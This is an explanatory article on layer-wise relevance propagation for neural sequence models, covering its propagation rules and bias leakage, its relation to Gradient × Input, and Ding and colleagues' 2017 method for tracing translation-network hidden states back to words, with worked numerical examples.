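# Relevance propagation for explaining hidden representations in neural sequence models

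## Hidden states, word scores and the propagation method of 2015

Relevance propagation explains a number that a neural network has computed, such as the score a classifier gives to one category. It divides that number backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input has a share, called its relevance. An input's relevance is positive if it raised the number and negative if it lowered it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the best-known version, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision.

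Researchers soon applied LRP to networks that process text. In these networks, they often want to explain a hidden state, the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in a sentence. Most of the computation in translation systems and language models uses hidden states, but their numbers are unlabeled, and a person cannot tell which words a hidden state came from by looking at it.

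### How a network builds a hidden state

A network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector whose values are learned in training. Each coordinate of an embedding or hidden state is a neuron. Many systems also split rare words into pieces, and each whole word or piece is usually called a token.

A recurrent network moves through the sentence one word at a time. At step $t$ it combines the embedding $x_t$ with the hidden state of the step before:

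$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias vector $b$ are learned, and tanh maps each result into the range from −1 to 1. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on the earlier words, $h_t$ depends on every word so far. But an early word's influence passes through $U$ and tanh again at each step, and in practice the last states of a plain recurrent network mostly reflect the most recent words.

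The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with a memory cell and gates. A gate is a neuron with a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies another neuron and so sets how much of it passes on. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give the standard cell as six equations. With $h_t$ for the hidden state they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_t &= \tanh(W_a x_t + U_a h_{t-1} + b_a) && \text{new content}\\
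i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot a_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{memory cell}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The cell can keep information about a word from the start of a long sentence until the end if the forget gate stays near 1, but a gate value near 0 erases it.

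Translation systems combine an encoder, which turns the source sentence into a sequence of hidden states, with a decoder, which produces the translation word by word. Attention links the two networks. Before each output word $s$, a scoring function compares the decoder's state with every encoder state $h_t$, and the scores are converted into weights $A_{s,t}$. The decoder then receives a context vector, the weighted sum $\sum_t A_{s,t} h_t$, which gives more weight to source positions that match well. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) notes that attention lets the model connect two words regardless of the distance between them.

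The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, drops recurrence and uses attention between the positions of the text itself. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of position $i$ and the key of position $j$ give a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

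$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In a model that generates text from left to right, $j$ and $m$ run only over positions up to $i$. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the purpose of attention as mixing context into the current token's representation. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, multiplies their outputs by another matrix and adds the results.

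The rest of the layer also affects relevance. A residual connection adds the attention block's input to its output, so the result still contains the original vector. Layer normalisation takes each vector, subtracts the mean of its neurons, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

### What attention weights leave out

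After a few such layers, the vector above a word also reflects the words around it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured how much each input token contributes to the hidden states above it. In the first three layers, the token at the same position was always the largest contributor. In later layers, the states included so much context that another token often contributed more.

Estimates of how much of the original word remains differ. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports an earlier estimate of around 10% on average for the last layer, while its own method gave 41% for the last layer of a translation encoder. The two analyses used different models and measures, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to treat any one percentage as a plain fact about a network.

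Each attention weight connects one position to another, but it describes only one step in the mixing of information between positions. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) gives two reasons why a head that attends to a word's position need not copy that word into the new hidden state. The vector at that position comes from the previous layer and already contains information from other words, and the feed-forward network that follows can blend the heads' outputs or discard some of them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, conclude that the mixing increases from layer to layer and makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore analyse the whole attention block, including its residual connection and layer normalisation.

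One can analyze which words formed a hidden state or what the state did for the output. The measurements of 2019 and 2022 do the first, working from the state back to the input. The second kind of analysis works from the output back to the state. *CRANE* (2026), for example, uses LRP in this way to score neurons inside multilingual language models by their contribution to output in a given language. The two analyses can give different results, because a word may contribute a good deal to a hidden state even if the later layers make no use of that contribution.

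### Messages between neurons

Bach and colleagues define LRP through messages. The message $R_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ sends back to neuron $i$, one of its inputs. Messages have to satisfy two local equations:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k}$$

The left equation requires neuron $k$ to pass on exactly as much relevance as it has. The right equation sets the relevance of neuron $i$ to the sum of the messages from all the neurons it feeds.

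The example network in the 2015 paper has seven neurons. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are the inputs, neurons 4, 5 and 6 form a hidden layer, and neuron 7 is the output. The relevance of neuron 7 is the network's output, $R_7 = f(x)$. Neuron 7 sends this relevance in messages to neurons 4, 5 and 6, and each of them splits the relevance it receives among its own inputs. Input 3 feeds neurons 5 and 6, so its relevance is the sum of their messages to it, $R_{3 \leftarrow 5} + R_{3 \leftarrow 6}$.

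Conservation over the whole network follows from the two local equations. One writes the total relevance of a layer as a double sum over messages and swaps the order of summation:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_k \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_k R_k$$

Two neighbouring layers thus have the same total relevance. Repeating the step from the output down to the input gives $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$, where the sum runs over the inputs. Arras and colleagues, in the 2019 chapter on LSTMs, compare this to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, which states that the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. They also point out that the scheme works on any network without loops, which includes a recurrent network once its time steps are unrolled. The procedure can also start at a single neuron of a hidden state instead of at the output, an approach researchers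 used for translation in 2017.

### Many divisions with the same total

The equations fix the total relevance a neuron passes to its inputs, but not how that total is divided among them. For example, a neuron with no bias and two inputs that contribute 3 and −1 has a value of 2. If its relevance is also 2, the equations allow any two input relevances that sum to 2. These could be 1 and 1, 1.5 and 0.5 (a division by absolute size), 3 and −1, or even 100 and −98.

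Bach and colleagues use the division by absolute size as a counterexample. It satisfies conservation, but every input gets the sign of the output, so an input that pulled the value down appears to support it. They conclude that conservation alone does not make a decomposition unique or meaningful. They present LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, so a user has to choose a rule on other grounds.

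The rules of the 2015 paper follow the forward computation. Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, which is the input's value times the connection weight, and $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ for the total with the bias $b_j$. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j$$

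With $\varepsilon = 0$, the example gives 3 and −1, the inputs' actual contributions. The small constant $\varepsilon$ is meant for cases where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the inputs contribute 3 and −2.99, for a total of 0.01, and the neuron has a relevance of 1. Without this stabiliser, the messages are 300 and −299. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 halves them to 150 and −149.5, which are still very large and now add up to 0.5 rather than 1.

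The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by keeping separate accounts for positive and negative contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The superscripts denote the positive and negative parts, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums, each including the matching part of the bias. For the neuron with contributions 3 and −1, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ gives relevances of 2 and 0, so negative evidence is ignored. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$, the relevances are 4 and −2. With $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, they are 1 and 1, which hides the opposition between the two inputs, just as an equal split does.

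The sign of $\beta$ differs between papers. Later work treats the negative part as a magnitude and subtracts it, so the condition becomes $\alpha - \beta = 1$. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) both use this form. The setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in the 2015 paper's notation is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in theirs.

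Neither rule assigns relevance to the activation function. A neuron's relevance passes unchanged through tanh or through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Bach and colleagues justify this by noting that both functions never decrease and map zero to zero, so the contributions before the function remain a sensible measure of each input's effect on the neuron's output.

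### Where relevance leaks

In practice the totals rarely match exactly. The bias takes part in computing $z_j$, but no input stands behind it. Under the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$, the inputs of a neuron together get

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its value rises to 3. The inputs still get 3 and −1, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. If the bias is −1, the value falls to 1 but the inputs still get 3 and −1, so the layer below ends up with more relevance than the layer above. The stabiliser can only absorb relevance. With no bias and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the messages are 2.4 and −0.8, and the stabiliser absorbs 0.4 of the original 2.

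Arras and colleagues, in the 2019 chapter, treat the bias as an extra neuron with the constant value 1. This neuron receives a share of the relevance like any other and keeps it, since it has no inputs. The alternative is to distribute the bias's share among the real inputs. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) combines both options in one formula with a switch. The switch either divides the bias term equally among the inputs, which keeps the total relevance constant, or lets the bias absorb its share, which was the default. Equal division also assigns relevance to inputs with the value zero, even though they contributed nothing.

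The alpha-beta rule also loses relevance to biases. In addition, when all contributions to a neuron are positive, there are no negative contributions to offset them, so with $\alpha = 2$ the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, show a small network in which this turns an output of 6 into an input total of 18. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that under the epsilon rule, the fractions a neuron passes on add up to a total that varies across the layer, so one correction factor per layer cannot repair the loss.

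The usefulness of an explanation can depend on how much relevance leaks to the biases. Gibaru and Nyiri ran several rules on VGG-16, an image classifier, and counted the biases as recipients of relevance. All the rules then conserved the output up to rounding error, but the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ assigned an average of 92% of the output to the biases. When the researchers blurred patches of the images in order of relevance, this rule's maps scored 0.053, against 0.431 for the rule with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and about zero for a random map. These image results may not carry over to text, but they show that conservation does not guarantee a useful explanation. The same paper derives the classical rules from a single minimisation principle, in which each rule corresponds to a different reference that the user must still choose.

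### Gradient × Input

The derivative of the output with respect to an input gives the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies this derivative by the input itself:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input needs one ordinary backward pass, which every deep-learning library provides. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows why this method and LRP give identical numbers under certain conditions, even though LRP divides up a value and is not defined in terms of small changes.

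Consider an input $i$, a layer of active ReLU neurons $j$ and an output $k$. An active ReLU leaves its total unchanged, so $x_j = z_j$. Two applications of the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ give

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{x_j} \cdot \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{x_k} \cdot R_k = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk}$$

The hidden value $x_j$ appears in one numerator and one denominator, so it cancels. The output value $x_k$ also cancels, because the procedure starts with $R_k = x_k$. This leaves the input times the sum, over all paths, of the product of the weights along each path. In this network, that sum is the derivative. An inactive ReLU has zero value and zero derivative, so both methods assign zero to paths through it. The hidden values in additional layers cancel in the same way.

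The derivation shows that the equivalence holds only if the nonlinear functions are ReLUs, the denominators include the biases, $\varepsilon$ is negligible, and the starting relevance is the output's value before any final sigmoid or softmax. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) state more generally, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, that the epsilon rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $g(z)/z$ replaces the derivative $g'(z)$ at each nonlinear function $g$. For an active ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1.

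For tanh, the epsilon rule and Gradient × Input can give very different scores. If a neuron computes $\tanh(x)$ with $x = 2$, its output is about 0.96, and the epsilon rule assigns all of it to the input. The curve is nearly flat at this point, with a derivative of about 0.07, so Gradient × Input gives only 0.14. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so for a sigmoid neuron the ratio $g(z)/z$ grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule produced no meaningful scores with sigmoids.

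Where the conditions hold, they also help explain the bias leak. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that in a ReLU network without biases, the Gradient × Input scores add up exactly to the output. In a network with biases, the biases account for the remainder, which is the same one the epsilon rule leaves. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the epsilon rule for linear layers through Gradient × Input, since it involves no division and needs no stabiliser.

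Sequence models mostly fall outside these conditions. Recurrent networks use tanh, and the proof by Ancona and colleagues excludes units that multiply two neurons, as every gate does. Rules for such products appeared from 2017 on. In a Transformer, the attention weights and layer normalisation depend on the input, so these operations are not the fixed weighted sums that the 2015 rules assume.

Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, sets an input to zero, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. It needs no propagation rules. In the example without a bias, it gives 3 and −1, as do Gradient × Input and the epsilon rule. In a nonlinear network the three methods can give different results, and leave-one-out needs an extra run for every word. Because it measures a real change in the output, the other methods are often compared against it.

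### From pixels to words

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to text, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. They trained a convolutional network to sort messages from twenty online discussion groups by topic, with 11,314 documents for training and 7,532 for testing. The network took each word as a vector of 300 numbers. It slid 800 filters over pairs of neighbouring words, applied a ReLU, kept each filter's largest value across the document, and computed the topic scores from these 800 values. It classified about 80% of the test documents correctly.

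On the way back, all the relevance of a filter goes to the word pair that produced its largest value. The epsilon rule, with the bias and the stabiliser shared out equally, then divides it among the coordinates of the word vectors. This yields 300 relevances per word, and nobody can read those. The researchers added them up:

$$R(w_t) = \sum_{d=1}^{300} R_{d,t}$$

Here $R_{d,t}$ is the relevance of coordinate $d$ of the word at position $t$. Since the coordinate relevances add up to the topic score, the word scores do too, and each keeps its sign. But positive and negative relevances can cancel in the sum, so a word with coordinate relevances of +5 and −5 gets the same score as a word that had no relevance in any coordinate.

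To test the scores, Arras and colleagues deleted words by setting their vectors to zero and measured the effect on accuracy. They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by the squared length of its gradient and so never gives a negative score. In correctly classified documents, they first removed the words with the highest scores for the true topic. Accuracy fell fastest with the LRP ranking, more slowly with sensitivity analysis and slowest with random deletion. In misclassified documents, they removed the lowest-scoring words first. Under LRP, these words are evidence against the true topic, and deleting them raised accuracy. Deleting the words with the lowest sensitivity affected accuracy less than deleting random words.

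The result supports signed scores over unsigned ones. It is weaker evidence for LRP in particular, because the study did not include Gradient × Input, a simpler method that would probably have done about as well. The network consists of ReLUs, maximum operations and weighted sums, so the two methods would give the same scores except that LRP shares out the bias and adds a small stabiliser.

A further experiment suggests that summing relevance over a word vector's 300 coordinates loses information about the topic. The researchers built one vector per document by adding up its word vectors, weighted either by one score per word or separately for each coordinate, and projected the results onto a plane. With one LRP score per word, the topics separated about as well as with sensitivity analysis, while the coordinate-wise LRP weights produced clear-cut clusters. This comparison is based on looking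 at the plots.

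## 2017: Tracing a translation network's hidden states back to words

In 2016, LRP was used to divide a topic classifier's score for each topic among the words. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, adapted LRP to start at any vector in a translation network and score the words that contributed to it. Such a network computes dozens of vectors for even a short sentence, and a mistake can begin in any of them.

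They wanted to help developers trace translation errors. Older statistical translation systems assembled a sentence from phrase pairs and grammar rules, so a developer could look up which rule had produced a wrong word. A neural system has no such rules, and its attention weights don't score the target words already written, even though those words also affect the next one.

### The vectors and their words

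The network follows the design that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Its encoder has two recurrent networks, one that reads the source sentence from left to right and one that reads it from right to left. The hidden state $h_i$ of source word $i$ joins their states at that position. For each target word $j$, attention combines these states into a context vector $c_j$, and the decoder computes its own state $s_j$ from $c_j$, the previous state $s_{j-1}$ and the previous target word.

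Encoder and decoder both use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble the LSTM but have no separate memory cell. A GRU computes a candidate state $\tilde{s}_j$ and mixes it with the old state:

$$s_j = (1 - g_j) \odot s_{j-1} + g_j \odot \tilde{s}_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the update gate. A second gate multiplies the old state inside the calculation of $\tilde{s}_j$. To pick a word, the network combines $s_j$, $c_j$ and the previous target word into 1,000 values, keeps the larger value of each pair, and converts the remaining 500 into word probabilities with a softmax.

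For every vector they want to explain, Ding and colleagues define a contextual word set, which contains the word vectors that influence it:

| Vector | Contextual words |
|---|---|
| Forward encoder state at word $i$ | Source words 1 to $i$ |
| Backward encoder state at word $i$ | Source words from $i$ to the end |
| Joined encoder state $h_i$ | All source words |
| Context vector $c_j$ | All source words |
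| Decoder state $s_j$ | All source words and the target words before $j$ |
| Target word embedding $y_j$ | All source words and the target words before $j$ |

The source words include an end-of-sentence token. The last row gives scores for $y_j$, an embedding that a network normally looks up in a table. The researchers interpret these scores as showing which words dominate in the softmax layer when the network generates word $j$.

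Earlier target words also count as inputs. After the network generates "New", it feeds the embedding of "New" back into the decoder. Any relevance that reaches this embedding stops there instead of continuing to the source word that led the network to generate "New". A high score for the target context can therefore include some indirect influence from the source sentence.

The row for the context vector $c_j$ leaves out the target words, although they affect $c_j$ through the attention weights. The network computes each weight from $h_i$ and the decoder's previous state $s_{j-1}$, which depends on the words written so far. The omission makes sense if one treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, and the paper gives no rule for passing relevance through the softmax that produces them. The scores for $c_j$ would then describe what was in the encoder states that the decoder used, but not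 why it gave those states so much weight.

### From neurons to a score per word

Suppose a hidden state $v$ has $M$ neurons and each contextual word vector $u$ has $N$ coordinates. The neuron-level relevance $r_{u_n \leftarrow v_m}$ is the share of hidden neuron $m$ that comes from coordinate $n$ of the word. Ding and colleagues require these shares to satisfy

$$v_m = \sum_{u \in C(v)} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r_{u_n \leftarrow v_m}$$

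where $C(v)$ is the contextual word set. The value of every hidden neuron must equal the sum of its relevances over all words and all their coordinates. A word's score for the whole hidden state is then a double sum:

$$R_{u \leftarrow v} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r_{u_n \leftarrow v_m}$$

This score is the word-level relevance of the hidden state, which the paper calls vector-level relevance. The relevance vector of $v$ lists the scores for all contextual words, so its length is the number of those words and does not depend on the number of neurons.

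In the network of Bahdanau and colleagues, a decoder state has 1,000 neurons and a word embedding has 620 coordinates. The double sum therefore combines 620,000 neuron-level relevances into the single number that the user sees for each pair of state and word.

For a classifier, Bach and colleagues require one chain of equal totals that starts at the output $f(x)$. The translation method has a separate conservation equation for each hidden neuron, and the starting relevance is the neuron's own value. If a neuron has the value −0.4, the words together have to account for −0.4. Adding up the equations for all $M$ neurons gives

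$$\sum_{u \in C(v)} R_{u \leftarrow v} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m$$

The word scores therefore add up to the sum of the hidden state's neuron values, which is harder to interpret than a topic score. A higher topic score makes the topic more likely, but the network doesn't use the plain sum of a thousand neurons, some of which may raise the next layer's values while others lower them. A positive word score means only that the word raised this sum. This problem led later researchers to keep each word's contribution as a vector.

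Unlike attention weights, relevance scores can be negative and have no fixed total, which the researchers call an essential difference. Because the total can vary, the same score for two hidden states need not indicate equal influence.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with a network that has already translated a sentence, so the values of all neurons are known. The user supplies a list of hidden states to explain.

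A forward pass computes a weight ratio for every connection. The ratio $w_{u \to v}$ is the fraction of neuron $v$'s relevance that its input $u$ will receive, and its formula depends on how the network combined the inputs. For a matrix multiplication, it is the input's share of the weighted sum:

$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\, u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\, u'}$$

This is the epsilon rule without the stabiliser and without the bias. For an element-wise product such as $v = u_1 \cdot u_2$, the ratio is the factor's share of the sum of the factors:

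$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{u}{\sum_{u'} u'}$$

For a maximum, the largest input has a ratio of 1 and the others have a ratio of 0, as in the 2016 topic classifier. The translation network needs this rule for its output layer.

The product ratio is new. If a gate is 0.5 and the signal is 2, their product is 1, and the ratios are 0.2 for the gate and 0.8 for the signal. These ratios add up to 1, so the product passes on all its relevance. The gate's share is then traced back through the weights that computed the gate until it also reaches words.

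But the formula compares the factors as though the network had added them. Halving either the gate or the signal would halve the product, so there is no obvious reason to give the signal four times as much relevance. The paper does not derive this ratio. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested the formula in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* on arithmetic problems with known answers, and it performed badly.

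After the forward pass, the algorithm takes each hidden state on the user's list in turn. It first sets the relevance of each neuron in the state to the neuron's value. It then goes backwards through the network and computes, for each earlier neuron $u$,

$$r_{u \leftarrow v} = \sum_{z \in \mathrm{OUT}(u)} w_{u \to z}\; r_{z \leftarrow v}$$

where $\mathrm{OUT}(u)$ contains the neurons that $u$ feeds directly. The order ensures that all of these have their relevance before the algorithm gets to $u$. In a GRU, a word's embedding feeds both gates and the candidate state, so it collects relevance from all three. When the pass reaches the word vectors, the algorithm adds up the relevances over coordinates and hidden neurons to get one score per word.

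Ding and colleagues give the running time as proportional to $|G| \times |V| \times O_{\max}$, where $|G|$ is the number of neurons in the network, $|V|$ is the number of hidden states to explain, and $O_{\max}$ is the largest number of outgoing connections of any neuron. Attention weights take much less extra computation, because the network already computes them when it translates. The researchers suggest computing relevances in parallel on graphics processors and storing them for reuse.

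If one only wants word scores, a single pass can start from all 1,000 of a state's neurons at once. This gives the same double sum as a separate pass for each neuron, because the weight ratios do not depend on the starting relevance.

The researchers say a major advantage of LRP over derivatives is that it does not need smooth or differentiable activation functions. This is true, but it matters little for this network, because its tanh and sigmoid functions are smooth and its developers trained it with gradients.

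### A two-word example

Suppose word A has the embedding (1, 2) and word B has the embedding (3, −1). A hidden state has two neurons with no biases or activation functions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_1 &= 2A_1 + A_2 + B_1 + B_2 = 2 + 2 + 3 - 1 = 6\\
v_2 &= -A_1 + A_2 - B_1 + B_2 = -1 + 2 - 3 - 1 = -3
\end{aligned}
$$

The first neuron starts with a relevance of 6. Its weight ratios are 2/6, 2/6, 3/6 and −1/6, so the four coordinates receive 2, 2, 3 and −1. Word A gets 4 and word B gets 2. The second neuron starts with a relevance of −3, and its coordinates receive −1, 2, −3 and −1, which gives A a total of 1 and B a total of −4. Over both neurons, A scores 5 and B scores −2, which add up to 3, the sum of the two neurons' starting relevances.

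The next layer has one neuron, $s = v_1 - v_2 = 6 + 3 = 9$. The explanation of $s$ starts with a relevance of 9. Since $v_1$ and $v_2$ contribute 6 and 3 to $s$, their ratios are 6/9 and 3/9, and their relevances are 6 and 3.

The relevance of $v_1$ is unchanged, so it again gives 4 to A and 2 to B. The relevance of $v_2$ has changed from −3 to 3, because $v_2$ is negative and enters $s$ with a minus sign. Its ratios are still 1/3, −2/3, 3/3 and 1/3, so the coordinates now receive 1, −2, 3 and 1, which gives −1 to A and 4 to B. The final scores are 3 for A and 6 for B.

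| Number to explain | Word A | Word B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $v_1$ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| $v_2$ | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Whole hidden state, $v_1 + v_2$ | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Next layer, $s = v_1 - v_2$ | 3 | 6 | 9 |

One can check the scores by removing word B. The hidden state becomes (4, 1), whose neurons add up to 5, so B had lowered the sum by 2. The next layer falls from 9 to 3, so B had raised it by 6. Both scores are correct. B looks like a negative influence in one layer and the main positive influence in the next because the scores for the hidden state weight both neurons by +1, while the next layer weights them by +1 and −1.

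### Biases and activation functions

The example leaves out two features of the real network. One is its bias terms, which Bahdanau and colleagues omit from their written equations for readability. Ding and colleagues also omit them from their ratios, which changes the explanation.

The earlier neuron, with contributions of 3 and −1 and a bias of 1, has a full value of 3. The published ratios, 3/2 and −1/2, divide this value into 4.5 and −1.5, whereas the epsilon rule gave 3 and −1. The published ratios therefore distribute the bias's contribution between the inputs.

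A large negative bias has a worse effect. If the bias is −3, the neuron's value is −1, and the relevances are −1.5 and 0.5. The input that raised the neuron's value now has negative relevance, and the input that lowered it has positive relevance. The conservation equation holds in both cases because the ratios always add up to 1, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

The backward pass also skips activation functions, as the 2015 rules do. Ding and colleagues justify this by citing the 2015 paper's statement that the method does not depend on the choice of nonlinear function. However, Bach and colleagues limit that statement to how a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs once that relevance is fixed. The function still affects the relevance itself through the neuron's value.

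The 2015 argument covers only functions that map zero to zero, so it also excludes the sigmoid in the gates. A gate without a bias outputs 0.5 exactly when its contributions add up to zero, and the weight ratio then divides by zero. This matters because the product rule sends relevance into the gates, and the published formulas contain no stabiliser for this case.

### Hidden states in working translations

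Ding and colleagues trained a Chinese-English network on 1.25 million sentence pairs, with 27.93 million Chinese and 34.51 million English words. They used GroundHog, an open-source toolkit for this type of network. The network reached a BLEU score of 32.73 on the NIST 2003 test sentences, which they used to select the model. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations.

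The network was typical for its time. In a comparison in *THUMT* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017), GroundHog scored 30.22 and 32.31 on the same sentences with two different training methods. *THUMT* also describes a visualization tool, based on the new method, that lets a user click on a node in a diagram of the network and see the relevance of each word below.

The study's pictures come from the NIST 2004 sentences. One shows the encoder states for "nian" (years), the third word of a phrase that means "in recent two years, USA". In the forward state, the word directly before it, "liang" (two), contributed more than the earlier "jin" (recent). In the backward state, relevance generally decreased with distance. For function words and punctuation marks, relevance was usually more concentrated on the word itself. One would expect this pattern from a recurrent network, so it is modest evidence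 that the method works.

A second figure traces the word "visit" in a translation that begins "my visit is to pray". The attention weight was highest for "canbai" (visit), as it should be. The relevance scores for the context vector were similar, but "shi" (is) also had some relevance. For the decoder state, most of the source and target words had high scores, which the researchers also saw for most target words in other sentences. For the target word embedding, "canbai" again had the highest score, and the English word "my" was also very important.

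The third example contains "zhaiwuguo" (debtor nation), which was missing from the network's limited vocabulary. The network put UNK, its placeholder for unknown words, in the right place and produced "the largest UNK in the world". The researchers conclude that the network used the surrounding source and target words to place it. They add that word order usually gets worse when a sentence has several unknown words.

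### Tracing translation errors

The researchers then looked at mistranslations. One Chinese sentence was about the Pakistani president winning votes of confidence in the senate and house. The network translated it as "pakistani president win over democratic vote of confidence in the senate", leaving out "zhong" (house).

The researchers examined position 12, where the network ended the sentence too early. The attention weights correctly pointed to "zhong", but the end-of-sentence token had a higher relevance score for the context vector. For the target word embedding, the end-of-sentence token and the preceding English word "senate" had the highest relevance scores.

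This is the clearest case where relevance and attention differ. The difference may be real, since the encoder state above "zhong" also contains information from other source words. But it could also arise because the double sum gives higher scores to words that affect many neurons in the same direction. Deciding between these explanations would require another measurement, such as leave-one-out.

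The same translation contains an extra word, "democratic". For this word, the attention weight was highest for "xinren" (confidence), while the end-of-sentence token and the English words already written had more relevance.

Another source sentence means that Americans have a tradition of honesty and admit their mistakes. The network's translation began "in the history of the history of the history of the americans". For the second "history", the most relevant words were "meiguoren" (Americans) and "lishi" (history) in the source and the English "the" just before it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the repetition came from the target context as well as from wrong attention.

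However, the first "history" also followed "the" and was not an error. The study includes no figure for that first occurrence, so readers cannot tell whether "the" scored unusually high before the repetition or scores high before any noun.

In a third sentence, the topic of a meeting was cross-Atlantic relations, but the network wrote that it was "to forge ahead". Nothing in the source corresponds to "forge". The attention weight was highest for "kuadaxiyang" (cross-Atlantic), but many source and target words had high relevance. The researchers report that the network is more likely to produce an unrelated word when the relevance for that word is spread over many words. They don't report how often relevance is spread out for correct words, which one would need to know to use it as a warning sign.

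In the last case, the translation loses a negation. The source sentence means that there can be no talk of development without a solution to the problem of subsistence, but the translation says "we will talk about development". The network wrote "about" even though both attention and relevance correctly gave the highest score at that position to the source word "bu" (not). The researchers suggest that the target words "will talk" may have determined the next word.

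The negation case shows a limit of explaining hidden states. The score of "bu" measures how much it added to the sum of a vector's neurons, and it can be high even if the network does not use that information. To find out why the network produced "about" rather than a negation, one would have to explain the difference between the two words' output scores.

### What the case studies can establish

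One of Ding and colleagues' four conclusions is that attention alone is not enough to understand how a network generates a word. This conclusion does not depend on the details of LRP, because the attention weights cover only the source sentence, while the decoder also uses the words it has already generated.

The second finding is that a word's relevance can vary a good deal between layers. The pictures show this, but in the two-word example B can go from −2 to 6 in an ordinary calculation. A change in score from one layer to the next is therefore weak evidence that the network has begun to treat the word differently.

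Their third conclusion is that the target context is critical and that developers should control both contexts to get correct translations. The first claim is plausible given how the decoder works. Testing the second would require changing the target context and seeing whether the error goes away, and the study includes no such experiment. It also has no such test for the last finding, that ending a sentence too early can cause omissions, unrelated words and cut-off translations. An early end cuts a translation short, but in the example it could also result from whatever made the network miss "zhong".

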